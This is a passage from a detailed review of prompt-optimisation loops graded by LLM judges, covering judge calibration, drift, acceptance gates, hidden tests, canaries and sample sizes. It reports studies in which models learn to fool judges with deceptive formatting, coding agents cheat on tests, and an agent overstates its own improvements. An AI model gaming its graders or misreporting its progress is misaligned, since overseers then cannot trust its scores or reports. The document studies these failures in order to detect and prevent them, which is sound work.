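Selection also limits the distance itself. Choosing the best of *n* outputs moves the model by at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.84 for 16 outputs. If scores run from 0 to 1, *M* can be as large as 2, and the formula then allows the gap to change by up to 1.92. The gap can't change by more than 2 in any case, so the limit rules out almost nothing. Changing a prompt has no comparable limit on distance, because one added line can change a model's behaviour completely.

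The limit also doesn't indicate which method will do more harm. Suppose a model gives three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and the judge wrongly gives the second one full marks:

| | First output | Second output | Third output | Distance from start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| Large change | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.280 |
| Small change | 33% | 40% | 27% | 0.013 |

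The small change widens the gap because it makes the judge's mistake more common, while the large change makes the mistake rarer even though it moves the model about twenty times as far.

Wahi also works through an example with five possible outputs, using simple formulas to stand in for the three methods. Average quality starts at 0.31. In one version, the judge overrates two rare, poor outputs. In the other, it overrates the most common output, which is worthless. Applying each method at full strength gives these results for true quality:

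| What the judge overrates | Stand-in for training | Best of 4,096 outputs | Stand-in for prompting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare outputs | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| The most common output | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The stand-in for prompting does best in the first version because it can't move far enough to concentrate on the rarest output. In the second version, the flaw is close enough to reach, so this restriction offers no protection. The example shows that the ranking of the methods can depend on where the judge's mistakes lie. It isn't evidence about how often each method goes wrong, and real prompts don't follow Wahi's formula.

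A general argument still favours some caution about training. If training can produce every behaviour that prompting can, its worst possible result must be at least as bad as prompting's. But the optimiser may not find that result. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with search without training at finding loopholes in social regulations. Given the same number of attempts, reinforcement learning did better, and it rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that authorities had since closed. The comparison covers only one kind of task, so it doesn't establish a general ranking either.

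### Which mistake gets exploited first

A judge may have many flaws, and a loop won't necessarily find the worst one first. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted the order by multiplying how often the model already produces a certain kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it. They call the product exposure. If a model gives an empty answer once in 1,000 attempts and the judge accepts 90% of them, the model gets 0.9 undeserved rewards per 1,000 attempts. If it gives another kind of bad answer once in 100 attempts and the judge accepts 30% of those, it gets three per 1,000, so training should exploit that flaw first.

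Lyu and colleagues tested this by training a small model on maths problems. Some of their judges accepted a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:" as correct, even with the correct answer to compare against. The model produced these answers too rarely for training to exploit them, so the experimenters first taught it to produce them occasionally. Training then exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six.

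The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. It rarely earned a reward honestly on these, so a trick the judge accepted stood out more in training. This fits Zhou's finding that low accuracy leaves more room for reward hacking.

In a prompt loop, the first of the two numbers may matter less. Training can only reinforce a trick that the model tries, but a rewriter can learn from the critiques what the judge wants and tell the target model to do it every time, even if the model has never done it before. A trick too rare for training to find could then enter a prompt in a single round.

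### Would a stronger judge solve it?

On an optimistic view, judges will improve faster than the tricks used against them. GPT-4 inflated the essay scores less than GPT-3.5, and larger judges delayed reward hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiments. *RLSR* (2025), which trained models on a judge's verdicts, found that models quickly learned to fool small judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, while GPT-4o resisted. This result suggests judges could stay ahead, at least in formal reasoning.

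But some tricks also work on stronger judges. In Zhou's experiment, a judge with 14 billion parameters accepted 57% of the small model's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards, although the small model had never trained against that judge. When three judges from different companies had to agree, they still passed 65% of the wrong answers on average across three runs. Training directly against the three judges' joint verdict taught the model to satisfy all of them.

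Greater accuracy on ordinary answers may not help either. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges, one 97.9% accurate and the other 93.3%. On hard problems, training exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one run. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept certain odd answers, which were too rare in ordinary tests to lower its accuracy.

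How the judge works can matter more than its size. Zhou told a judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when told to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. On the coding task, the method helped the larger judges but made the smallest one slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that code can compare exactly, which rules out summaries and legal essays.

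Even a strong judge is limited by the information it is given. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly change a product whose success depended on how simulated users responded. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them the result stayed the same or got worse. A strong judge read the full text, every change and its own earlier verdicts, but not the users' responses. Of the changes it accepted, 44% had made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a second task, where the text showed whether the agent had succeeded, the same judge accepted no false improvements.

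Park and Choi describe their paper as a preliminary draft, and it covers one agent and few tasks. Most of the judges in the other experiments were small or are now old, so the tricks that worked on them may well fail on a leading model of late 2026. Without the data, that model's predictions of how users will respond would still be guesses.

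## Recalibrating the judge

If a loop can exploit the judge's mistakes, one response is to correct the judge. Many teams add a second loop that revises the judge's own prompt. This loop tries to raise the judge's agreement with reference labels, so it needs outputs that people have already graded. A round goes like this:

1. Run the judge on the labelled outputs.
2. Measure agreement, either as the share of exact matches or as the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's score and the label.
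3. Ask a model to explain the mismatches.
4. Have a model write a new judge prompt, with a revised rubric or added examples of graded outputs.
5. Test the new prompt on other labelled outputs, and keep it if agreement improves.

Human labels are expensive, so Zhen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization*, start with none and ask people to grade only the most informative cases. Their program picks cases where the judge's score varies most with changes to the randomness setting or the wording of the input, and it spreads its choices across topics. In their example, a judge rates how likely a text is to be hate speech. People give 0.70 to a sentence claiming that a certain group struggles in leadership because its members "think differently", and the prompt is then revised so that the judge counts stereotypes presented as fact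 towards the rating. In tests with 2024 models, the method could request labels for up to half the training cases, but about a third of that number was usually enough.

If a program chooses cases for human review by how much the judge's scores vary, it may never send a person the mistakes the judge makes every time, because those scores don't vary. Difficult cases also give a poor estimate of how often the judge and people ordinarily agree, so a team needs a separate random sample for testing.

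### Six rounds on 54 repositories

Wahi ran a calibration loop on a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5 and scored seriously flawed code too high. One backend service allocated memory in a busy loop without releasing it, so it would eventually crash. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1. A user-interface component that never closed its event subscriptions got 4 overall from the judge and 2 from the expert. A third piece of code contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and called the error handling defensive, so it had identified the relevant code but misinterpreted its effect.

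The judge for contract reviews made the opposite mistake. One clause broke the company's rules by setting a 36-month term with automatic renewal, and it contained a stray semicolon. The target model reported the term, but the judge failed it for not reporting the semicolon.

In rounds 2 to 5, Wahi tried to make the code judge stricter and more careful by adding to its instructions. In round 6, Wahi left the rubric unchanged and only had the judge write its rationale before its score instead of after it.

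| Round | Change | Exact matches | Share | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 of 54 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions against leniency | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in backend code | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
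| 6 | Rationale before score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Wahi reports that the last change gained 9.3 points, but this compares it with round 5, the worst of the six. The judge matched the label on three more repositories than it did with the original rubric. Even if those were the only three on which the two versions differed, round 6 would do better on all three by chance one time in eight. If other repositories changed in both directions, the evidence is weaker still. The drop in mean absolute error from 0.67 to 0.57 is more encouraging, because this measure also counts ratings that moved closer to the label without matching it. But each round ran only once, and Wahi doesn't report how much the error varies between runs.

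The labels are also a problem, because senior engineers scored only 15 of the repositories. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 of theirs on average, and used it to label the other 39. All three extra matches could therefore be with the model's scores rather than the engineers'.

The prompt also did much better on the cases used to tune it, matching 80% of the labels on a subset of 15 repositories but only 51.9% on all 54. That implies 12 matches in the subset and 16 among the other 39, or 41%. (Elsewhere Wahi gives the size of the subset as ten, which would imply 20 matches among the other 44, or 45%.) Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting, which is probably at least part of the explanation. However, the tuning subset appears to be the same 15 repositories that the engineers scored. Agreement on the rest could also be lower because some of their labels, which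 came from a model, are wrong. Human scores for a few of those 39 would help separate the two explanations.

Wahi concludes that a judge can ignore the wording of a rubric but can't avoid a fixed order of output. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) partly supports the first claim. It reversed the meaning of rubric criteria for 1,000 medical conversations and left the conversations unchanged, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% did in one set of results and 32.2% in another. However, a small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites.

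The evidence on putting the rationale first is mixed. In Soumik's tests, reasoning before the verdict didn't lower any judge's agreement with people. But *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared six versions of the instructions for grading medical conversations, and the grades agreed least with doctors when the instructions asked for an explanation first. On a 0-to-1 measure of agreement, that version scored 0.619, which was 0.062 below the plain guideline. The two prompts differed in other ways, so the order may not explain the gap.

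### Where labels helped

Adding graded examples to the judge's prompt may work better than describing the standard in more detail. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) tested this on a judge for ChatInvent, an AstraZeneca assistant that helps chemists design molecules and plan how to make them. Five experts graded 30 answers on four criteria, such as completeness and relevance. The researchers drew examples for the judge's prompt from 20 of the answers and tested the judge on the other 10. Its agreement with the experts' majority vote rose from 0.80 to 0.86, with half credit for a score one step away.

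The ten answers received four scores each, so the gain amounts to about five of the 40 scores moving one step closer to the experts'. The result is promising but could easily change with another ten answers. The judge also remained slightly too strict about completeness. Before the change, it had scored seven of the 30 answers lower than the experts did, often because a table lacked a column that the experts didn't consider essential. Afterwards it scored five lower, apparently including answers that had been used as examples.

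Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, build the whole metric automatically. Their program searches for a combination of small detectors, each for one kind of fault, that agrees with ten reference examples. It also uses the consensus on unlabelled outputs and checks the result against further reference examples held out of the search. A second loop uses the metric to improve an agent's written skills while the metric continues to change.

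They tested this on writing code, querying company databases and writing reports. The evolved metric produced 88% to 110% of the improvement that the same loop achieved with correct answers or, where there were none, with the best available rubric. Without the safeguards based on the reference examples, the metric became a meaningless check. On the reports, the agent's skills also evolved to exploit the rubric. An independent judge detected this, and adding one detector fixed it. Another judge then picked the new reports over the original ones in 77% of the pairs that it didn't call a tie. So ten examples were enough to start a useful metric, but it still needed outside checks, which for the reports were also models.

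Using no labels and clarifying the rubric wherever several judges disagree would be cheaper. Han and Kim tried this with five judges from three companies. They split each rubric into separate criteria, found the ones that caused the most disagreement, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. On news summaries, agreement among the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose by 0.069. Rewriting the same number of other criteria had little effect. But agreement with human experts didn't improve, changing by −0.007 with a plausible range from −0.037 to 0.021. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement clearly changed. A team that measured only agreement among its judges could conclude that the rubric for summaries had improved, even though the judges' scores were no closer to the experts' scores.

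### Judge drift

A judge that agrees with people today may stop doing so even if its model and prompt stay the same. Customers may start asking different questions, or the company may change its policy. Kleinkop et al. call this loss of agreement judge drift, and treat recalibration as regular maintenance. In their system, PromptOps, a controller decides when to recalibrate, a dispatcher chooses the optimisation method, a sample selector picks the feedback to learn from, and an optimiser writes the new judge prompt.

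They tested it on German and English conversations with shopping chatbots, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Each run processed 500 turns in order, and the optimiser could learn only from turns already processed. The mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. The system recalibrated on a schedule, including at turns 163, 265 and 417.

The table shows the percentage by which recalibration reduced the judge's mean absolute error, compared with the original prompt. Negative numbers mean that recalibration made the judge worse. Low-First and Split are two of the three patterns of change tested, and each figure is the median of three runs.

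| Judge, method and pattern | Before the change | Just after it | After one recalibration | After two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GEPA plus selected examples, Low-First | 50.6 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, rewritten rubric, Low-First | 58.0 | −12.1 | 10.8 | 24.9 |
| Gemma 4, added rules and examples, Low-First | 58.7 | 31.3 | 45.8 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, rewritten rubric, Split | 55.2 | −77.7 | −106.4 | 35.8 |

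By the end, all 12 tested combinations of judge and method were again better than the original prompt, but most hadn't regained their earlier advantage. In the last row, after the first recalibration following the change, the judge's error was more than twice its error with the original prompt.

The sample selector may explain this. It gives the optimiser the turns since the last recalibration to learn from, and the batch before those to test new prompts on. At turn 265, the optimiser learned from turns 164 to 265, half of which came before the change. It chose the winning prompt using turns 96 to 163, which all came before the change, so the test favoured prompts that suited the old mix of scores. Kleinkop et al. also suspect that the prompts had become too specialised, but their experiments don't establish the cause.

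Recalibrating in response to errors worked better than recalibrating on a schedule in most of a smaller set of tests. When the controller recalibrated as soon as the average error over the last 20 turns reached 0.4, the overall error fell from 0.53 to 0.47 with rewritten rubrics and from 0.59 to 0.49 with GEPA. This setting recalibrated most often, so it used more compute. In all these experiments, the system received the correct human score straight after each turn. Real feedback arrives late, covers few cases and is sometimes wrong, so a live system would probably recover more slowly.

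### When the judge and the task prompt both change

Recalibration creates a problem for the main loop, because a score from the new judge doesn't mean the same as a score from the old one. Suppose a team revises both the task prompt and the judge between two rounds. Running every combination might give these pass rates:

| | Old judge | New judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old task prompt | 70% | 82% |
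| New task prompt | 66% | 78% |

The new task prompt scores four points lower than the old one with either judge, but the more lenient judge in the second round adds 12 points. The log would contain only the 70% from the first round and the 78% from the second, so the drop would look like an eight-point gain.

Changes of this size do occur. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro score the same material under its usual instructions and under stricter ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stricter instructions lowered the average score by up to 0.15 for chatbot answers and 0.23 for summaries. So rewording a judge's prompt can change how harshly it marks, even if judges often fail to follow a reversed criterion. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), the average score of the same 20 reports fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the judging switched to their full text.

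A loop can also exploit this, by design or by accident. *DecoEvo*, which revises a rubric and a model's instructions together, warns against choosing new rubrics by the current model's score, because the easiest way to raise that score may be to make the rubric easier to satisfy.

The simplest precaution is to store old outputs and have the new judge score them again. This fills in the table's missing cells and makes the two task prompts comparable, but it can't show which judge is more accurate. For that, the team needs a fixed set of outputs with human labels. Because the outputs and labels don't change, any lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. Comparing both judges' scores with the labels shows whether the new judge is more accurate or just gives higher scores.

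Li uses such a set to monitor judges that a provider might change without notice. The current judge keeps rescoring the frozen items alongside the new ones, and a statistical test checks for changes in the gap between its scores and the human labels. Li tested the system on chatbot answers in a simulation where the judge became 0.25 harsher. With 200 frozen items and one rescored for every five new ones, the system correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. With 50 frozen items and one rescored for every 20 new ones, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60. Repeatedly testing a moving average, a common practice, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

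The team must not use the frozen cases to calibrate the judge, or agreement on them will become as misleading as the 80% agreement on Wahi's tuning subset. Because the frozen cases come from older task prompts, the team still needs fresh labels on recent outputs to detect reward hacking.

### When people change their minds

Relying on a frozen set means assuming people would still give the same labels. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) questioned this assumption in *Who Validates the Validators?* and introduced the term criteria drift. They asked nine people who build products with language models to create automatic checks for a model that extracted well-known names from tweets. Their tool, EvalGen, suggested criteria, collected the participants' grades for outputs, and picked the checks that best matched those grades.

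The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading was also how they found out what their criteria were. Some wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted the ones they had. Two participants at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough for most of the entries to be proper nouns. One gave some outputs bad grades just to be consistent with earlier grades, so even consistent labels may not reflect what a person currently thinks.

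Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle with more practice, because the changes depended on what the model produced, and a new model or prompt would produce something different. Their evidence is limited, since each participant spent at most 40 minutes with the tool, on a task that most of them hadn't chosen. Experts who have applied the same standard for years may change their criteria much less.

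A change of mind isn't necessarily an improvement either. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised what they wanted, or got used to a model that couldn't meet the original standard. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed people who evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds. In the first two rounds, they became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate, and they sometimes rewarded length and apparent effort over factual accuracy.

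Experts can also disagree from the start. In the drug-discovery study, the experts repeated their own scores 82% of the time when they saw the same answer again. One expert marked down 1 of 30 answers because the assistant had done less than it should, while another marked down 13. *GrowLoop* (2026), which tunes a rubric for judging conversations, had three experts rate 712 new responses and found sufficient consensus on only 51.1% of them. It measured the rubric's accuracy only on those responses, so the result doesn't cover the rest, where a judge has no agreed standard to match.

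In a calibration loop, agreement with the frozen labels can fall because the judge has become worse or because the labels no longer reflect what the team wants. To find out which, the team can ask the experts to regrade some of the frozen outputs without seeing their earlier grades. If their grades have changed, the team needs to relabel the set and rescore it with both the old and new judges before comparing any more rounds.

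## Checks that do not depend on the judge

Expert labels arrive slowly and cover few cases, but the acceptance gate has to accept or reject a new prompt every round. The simplest gate accepts any prompt that gets a higher score from the judge. A stricter gate also runs other checks and rejects a prompt that fails any of them, however high its score.

The main loop in Wahi's field report uses a gate of this kind:

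```
apply an edit if:   it passes every mechanical check  and  the reviewing model approves it
keep the edit if:   the pass rate afterwards is at least as high as before
```

The mechanical checks are plain code, and their rejections stand even if the reviewing model approves the edit. The reviewing model can also reject an edit that passes them. Because an edit has to pass the review and every mechanical check, an extra check can only reduce the number that get through. It will block some harmful edits and some good ones, so it is worth adding only if the harm it prevents outweighs the improvements it blocks.

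Wahi calls these layers deterministic, but the last condition relies on a judge in the two free-form contract suites, where a language model decides whether each case passes. The condition is independent of the judge only where code and fixed labels determine the pass rate.

### Reading an edit before testing it

Code can find some faults in the text of an edit with little computation. Wahi's parse check applies the edit to a copy of the prompt, then confirms that software can still read the prompt and that the required output format hasn't changed. One earlier edit changed the output from a single JSON object to a list of findings. The target model returned a list and classified the cases correctly, but the scoring code required an object and crashed. A format check would catch this, but it can't detect wrong content, so it would have passed the edit that deleted correct tax rules.

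Outputs need a similar check. OpenAI's 2026 notebook includes one for an agent that analyses a company's records. The check confirms that all the required files exist and that the agent's claims cite real source files, but a claim still passes if the cited file contradicts it.

Wahi also limits each edit to two changed instructions and one new example. The limit rises to five instructions if the diagnosing model reports that the prompt needs restructuring. Keeping edits small slows the build-up of rules written for particular training cases but, as Wahi points out in the later paper on reward hacking, it doesn't limit an edit's effect.

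New examples must use placeholder names and invented text. The reviewing model looks for runs of about ten or more words copied from a training case, but plain code could do this more reliably. Code couldn't determine whether a specific rule is legitimate. For example, a maximum contract length could have the same wording whether it came from a published standard or the rewriter inferred it from three failing cases.

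The last mechanical check searches new text for phrases that tell the target model to open files, browse or run commands. It finds only phrasings that somebody has listed.

### Counting the cases that broke

An edit to a prompt can raise its average score while breaking cases that used to work. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SAGE* with SkillOpt, which keeps any edit that raises the average validation score. Across four open models and five benchmarks, the accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the cases that the existing instructions solved.

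Their replacement gate counts only the cases that an edit fixed or broke, and ignores those where the old and new instructions both succeed or both fail. If the edit made no real difference, each counted case would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. Five fixed and three broken is weak evidence that the edit helped, since eight tosses give at least five heads 36% of the time. Eight fixed and none broken would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. The gate accepts an edit if a result at least that good would be unlikely enough by chance. It can also give broken cases extra weight and cap the share of previously solved cases that an edit may break.

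With the same number of proposed edits, this gate produced the highest final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, on average 8.7 points above SkillOpt's own gate. Counting fixes and breakages separately accounted for 6.2 of those points, and the significance test for the other 2.5. The share of broken cases fell to zero in 13 combinations, partly because the gate is designed to reject edits that break too much. The final scores are therefore better evidence, though the paper doesn't report how much they varied between runs. The gate also reuses its validation cases every round, so the test limits the risk of error in each comparison but not over the whole run.

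On a small suite, such a test is hard to pass. Even an edit that breaks nothing has to fix five cases before the probability of getting that result by luck falls below 5%, which is a gain of 29 percentage points in a suite of 17. A regression test also protects only the behaviour its cases cover.

### Keeping some cases hidden

A rewriter that sees all the test cases can write rules to fit them. Wahi therefore sets some cases aside at the start and never shows them to the models that diagnose, write and review edits. After each round, the program reads only the overall pass rate on these hidden cases, not which ones failed. It warns if the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the hidden ones, but it doesn't block the edit.

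*Self-Harness* (2026) accepts a new prompt only if the number of passes rises on either the visible or the hidden set of cases and does not fall on the other. This offers more protection, but the loop then selects prompts by their hidden results, so a fair final score needs a third set.

Hidden cases can also expose answers tailored to visible tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating by coding agents, hides 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. It flags any program that passes all the visible tests but fails a hidden one, and a person checks the flagged programs. Some cheating still goes undetected, because agents often combine a cheat with a partly general solution that passes many of the hidden tests. Hidden cases also can't reveal that a loop is exploiting a judge if that same judge grades the hidden cases.

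Wahi's suite of 100 cases is the only one with an informative held-out result. The score on its 19 held-out cases rose by 10.5 points, almost as much as the score on the 81 training cases (11.1). Wahi considers this unlikely to be a coincidence, but the held-out gain is only two cases. A new prompt that changed a quarter of the held-out results at random, with no real improvement, would still gain at least two cases about one time in four.

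### How many cases a five-point gain needs

Suppose the old prompt passes 70% of cases and the new one 75%. How many cases would give a team an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level? If each prompt runs on its own separate cases, the standard formula gives

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250 cases per prompt
```

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values for that significance level and that chance of detection. Running both prompts on the same cases needs fewer, because cases that are hard for both no longer add noise. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for such paired tests. If the new prompt fixes a share *f* of all cases and breaks a share *b*, it becomes

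```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (f + b − 0.05²) / 0.05²
```

| Cases fixed | Cases broken | Cases needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0% | about 150 |
| 10% | 5% | about 460 |
| 15% | 10% | about 780 |

The last row is the most realistic, because between 23% and 35% of the held-out results changed in Mitra and Mahmud's tests of rewritten prompts. Testing only whether the new prompt is better (a one-sided test) would take about a fifth fewer cases. Kotawala also warns against applying the usual discount for paired data to the result of an ordinary sample-size calculator, which gives half the number of cases needed with three of the five tools and formulas compared.

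Most suites are far smaller. OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) recommends about 50 examples, and OpenAI's 2026 notebook uses five recorded runs. Commey recommends 50 to 200 cases, with 100 as a practical minimum, and considers this enough to detect regressions with statistical confidence, but it is enough only for large regressions. If a quarter of the results change, 50 cases can reliably detect a difference of about 18 percentage points, 100 cases about 13, and 200 about 10.

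Common tools don't show this uncertainty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) states that promptfoo, the testing tool in OpenAI's 2026 notebook, reports no uncertainty. Arawjo's own package doesn't calculate statistics for fewer than 15 cases, which would rule out Wahi's smallest suite. Arawjo also found that significance tests on raw judge scores give too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with people, and recommends correcting the scores with a sample of human labels.

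A team can save effort by concentrating its tests on close decisions. The gate in *HERO* (2026) runs extra cases when a candidate's results are uncertain, and accepts a candidate only if it wins by a minimum margin. *AgentAssemble* (2026), which improves an agent that assembles 3D objects, runs each candidate three times on each of 40 objects and gives near misses three more runs per object. One candidate got the extra runs, and the gate still rejected it. Repeated runs reduce the noise in each case's result, but they can't make up for testing too few kinds of case.

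### Cases that nobody should pass

A faulty reference answer exposed the cheating in Wahi's early tests. It required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. Wahi now recommends planting one case with a faulty answer like this in every suite and calls it a canary, after the fake credentials that security teams use to detect intruders. A perfect score triggers a search for leaked answers before the gate can accept anything.

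A canary can reveal a leak even if nobody knows how the answers got out. It won't catch an agent that copies only some answers or deliberately fails the canary, or a prompt stuffed with terms the judge rewards, which needs no stolen answers. A lenient judge might also pass an honest answer to the canary, so a pass is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating.

Canaries should stay out of both the main score and the feedback. Otherwise, the rewriter would get the same failure in its feedback every round and might add a rule about full stops to the prompt.

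ImpossibleBench applies a similar idea to programming. One expected value in each problem's visible tests is wrong, so every correct program fails a test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) used these problems in experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents had instructions not to write special code for the test inputs, and to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. This is a better design than a single unpassable case, because an honest agent can report the fault and researchers can count how often agents cheat.

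### Dividing the work

In Wahi's loop, three models diagnose failures, write edits and review them. These models have no tools and can't open files. Only a coordinating agent can run tests and apply edits, so the model that writes an edit can't apply it or look up the answers. This separation doesn't remove blind spots the models share, and it offers little protection if the coordinating agent goes wrong.

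Setting the rules before anyone sees the results also helps. In *ExecCritic* (2026), the person responsible for a release first chooses the test cases, the minimum improvement, the regression tests and the budget. A new version must meet every condition, and nobody can remove an awkward case afterwards.

People can notice faults that no one thought to write a check for, such as a missing rubric or a strange compulsory preamble. OpenAI's 2026 notebook requires manual review before a new configuration replaces the old one. But a person who reads only the edit, like a reviewing model, can't see from the text how the target model will respond. A list of the cases the edit fixed and broke would give the reviewer much better evidence.

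### What Wahi's checks caught

Over about fifty rounds on ten suites, Wahi logged 13 rejections and reversions:

| Reason | Number |
| --- | --- |
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the target model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| An agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

The first row is the most informative because all six edits had passed both the mechanical checks and the model's review. The fall from 88.9% to 33.3% on one suite is equivalent to a drop from eight cases in nine to three in nine, so even a tiny suite can catch a failure that large.

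The other rows are weaker evidence. Both rejections for too many examples happened because the rewriter's instructions allowed three and the code allowed only one. Wahi's account leaves it unclear whether an automatic check or a person caught the placeholder. There was no comparison run without the checks, so we can't tell from the log how much they improved the final prompts. It is similarly unclear how much the release gate described in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) helped. It approved 36 of 38 evaluation runs and rejected the first two. No approved version later triggered a rollback, which could mean that the gate worked well or that its standards were easy to meet.

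Testing also uses almost all the tokens. In the one run for which Wahi kept full records, diagnosis, rewriting and review used about 15,000 tokens, while evaluation on the 100-case suite used about 45 million, so it makes sense to run the text checks first. None of the checks rejected anything in that run. At the same number of tokens per case, testing one prompt on 780 cases would take about 350 million.

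### A comparison with and without a gate

*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison that Wahi's report lacks. Its agents looked up patient data and prepared medical orders in a simulated health-record system, and code compared the results with correct answers. After each batch, a model proposed up to four edits to a short list of instructions in the agent's prompt.

The gate tested each edit on 36 earlier cases, half of which had previously failed and half of which had passed. It also reran the current instructions, so that it wouldn't blame an edit for failures that happen anyway. An edit had to produce a net improvement without increasing the number of failures among the cases that had passed. These are the average results with the open model gpt-oss-120b on 64 held-out cases:

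| Version | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No added instructions | 40.6% |
| Full gate | 88.8% |
| Gate that allows new failures if there are more fixes | 81.8% |
| No gate, up to four edits per batch | 63.5% |
| No gate, one edit per batch | 40.1% |
| Tests run but results ignored, edit chosen at random | 67.2% |

The last row shows that the extra computing alone can't explain the improvement, which came from using the test results to choose edits. A gate with only 36 cases could identify useful edits because the effects were large. The agents often repeated the same mistake, such as leaving out a date filter, so one good instruction could fix several cases. On open-ended tasks in an operating system, the full method gained only 0.9 points, which is within the variation between runs.

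Moll and colleagues also added a gate to five other methods of storing lessons. All five improved on familiar types of task, by between 1.6 and 15.0 points, but none clearly improved on new types. GRASP did, which they attribute to its short list of instructions, where edits can change or remove old instructions as well as add new ones.

### When a stricter gate does harm

Moll and colleagues' gate accepted only 16% of the proposed edits, and testing the edits took 411 of the 534 model calls per batch. Rejecting so many is useful if most proposals are bad, but a strict gate with a small test suite will also reject most good ones.

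Suppose one edit fixes 15% of cases and breaks 10%, while another fixes 10% and breaks 15%. On 50 cases, a lenient gate that accepts any rise in the score would accept the good edit about 70% of the time and the bad one about 20%. A strict gate that uses the coin-toss test at the 5% level would accept the good edit about 11% of the time and the bad one less than 1%. If half the proposed edits are good, the lenient gate improves the prompt several times as fast as the strict one. The strict gate does better only if fewer than about a quarter are good. A loop might therefore start with a lenient gate and tighten it as good edits become rarer.

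Rigid metrics can also reject correct work. In Wahi's compliance suites, the agent had to quote the faulty part of a clause. Code compared this with a reference quotation and passed the answer only if at least half of the different words across the two quotations appeared in both. If the reference has 50 different words and the agent quotes only the 20 that matter, the overlap is 40% and the answer fails. A loop that optimises for this score will push the agent to quote more than necessary.

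Retries weaken a gate in another way. Wahi's rewriter gets up to three attempts to get the reviewing model's approval and can see the objections to its earlier drafts. If a bad edit has a 20% chance of approval each time, three independent attempts raise that to 49%, and the objections could raise it further by showing the rewriter what the reviewer accepts. The system in *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026), which diagnoses faults in computer systems, also allows up to three retries and shows the rewriter the cases that its proposal failed. If those cases come from the held-out set, they are no longer hidden from the rewriter. *AgentAssemble* avoids this by reporting the gate's rejection to the rewriter but showing it only the records from the training cases.
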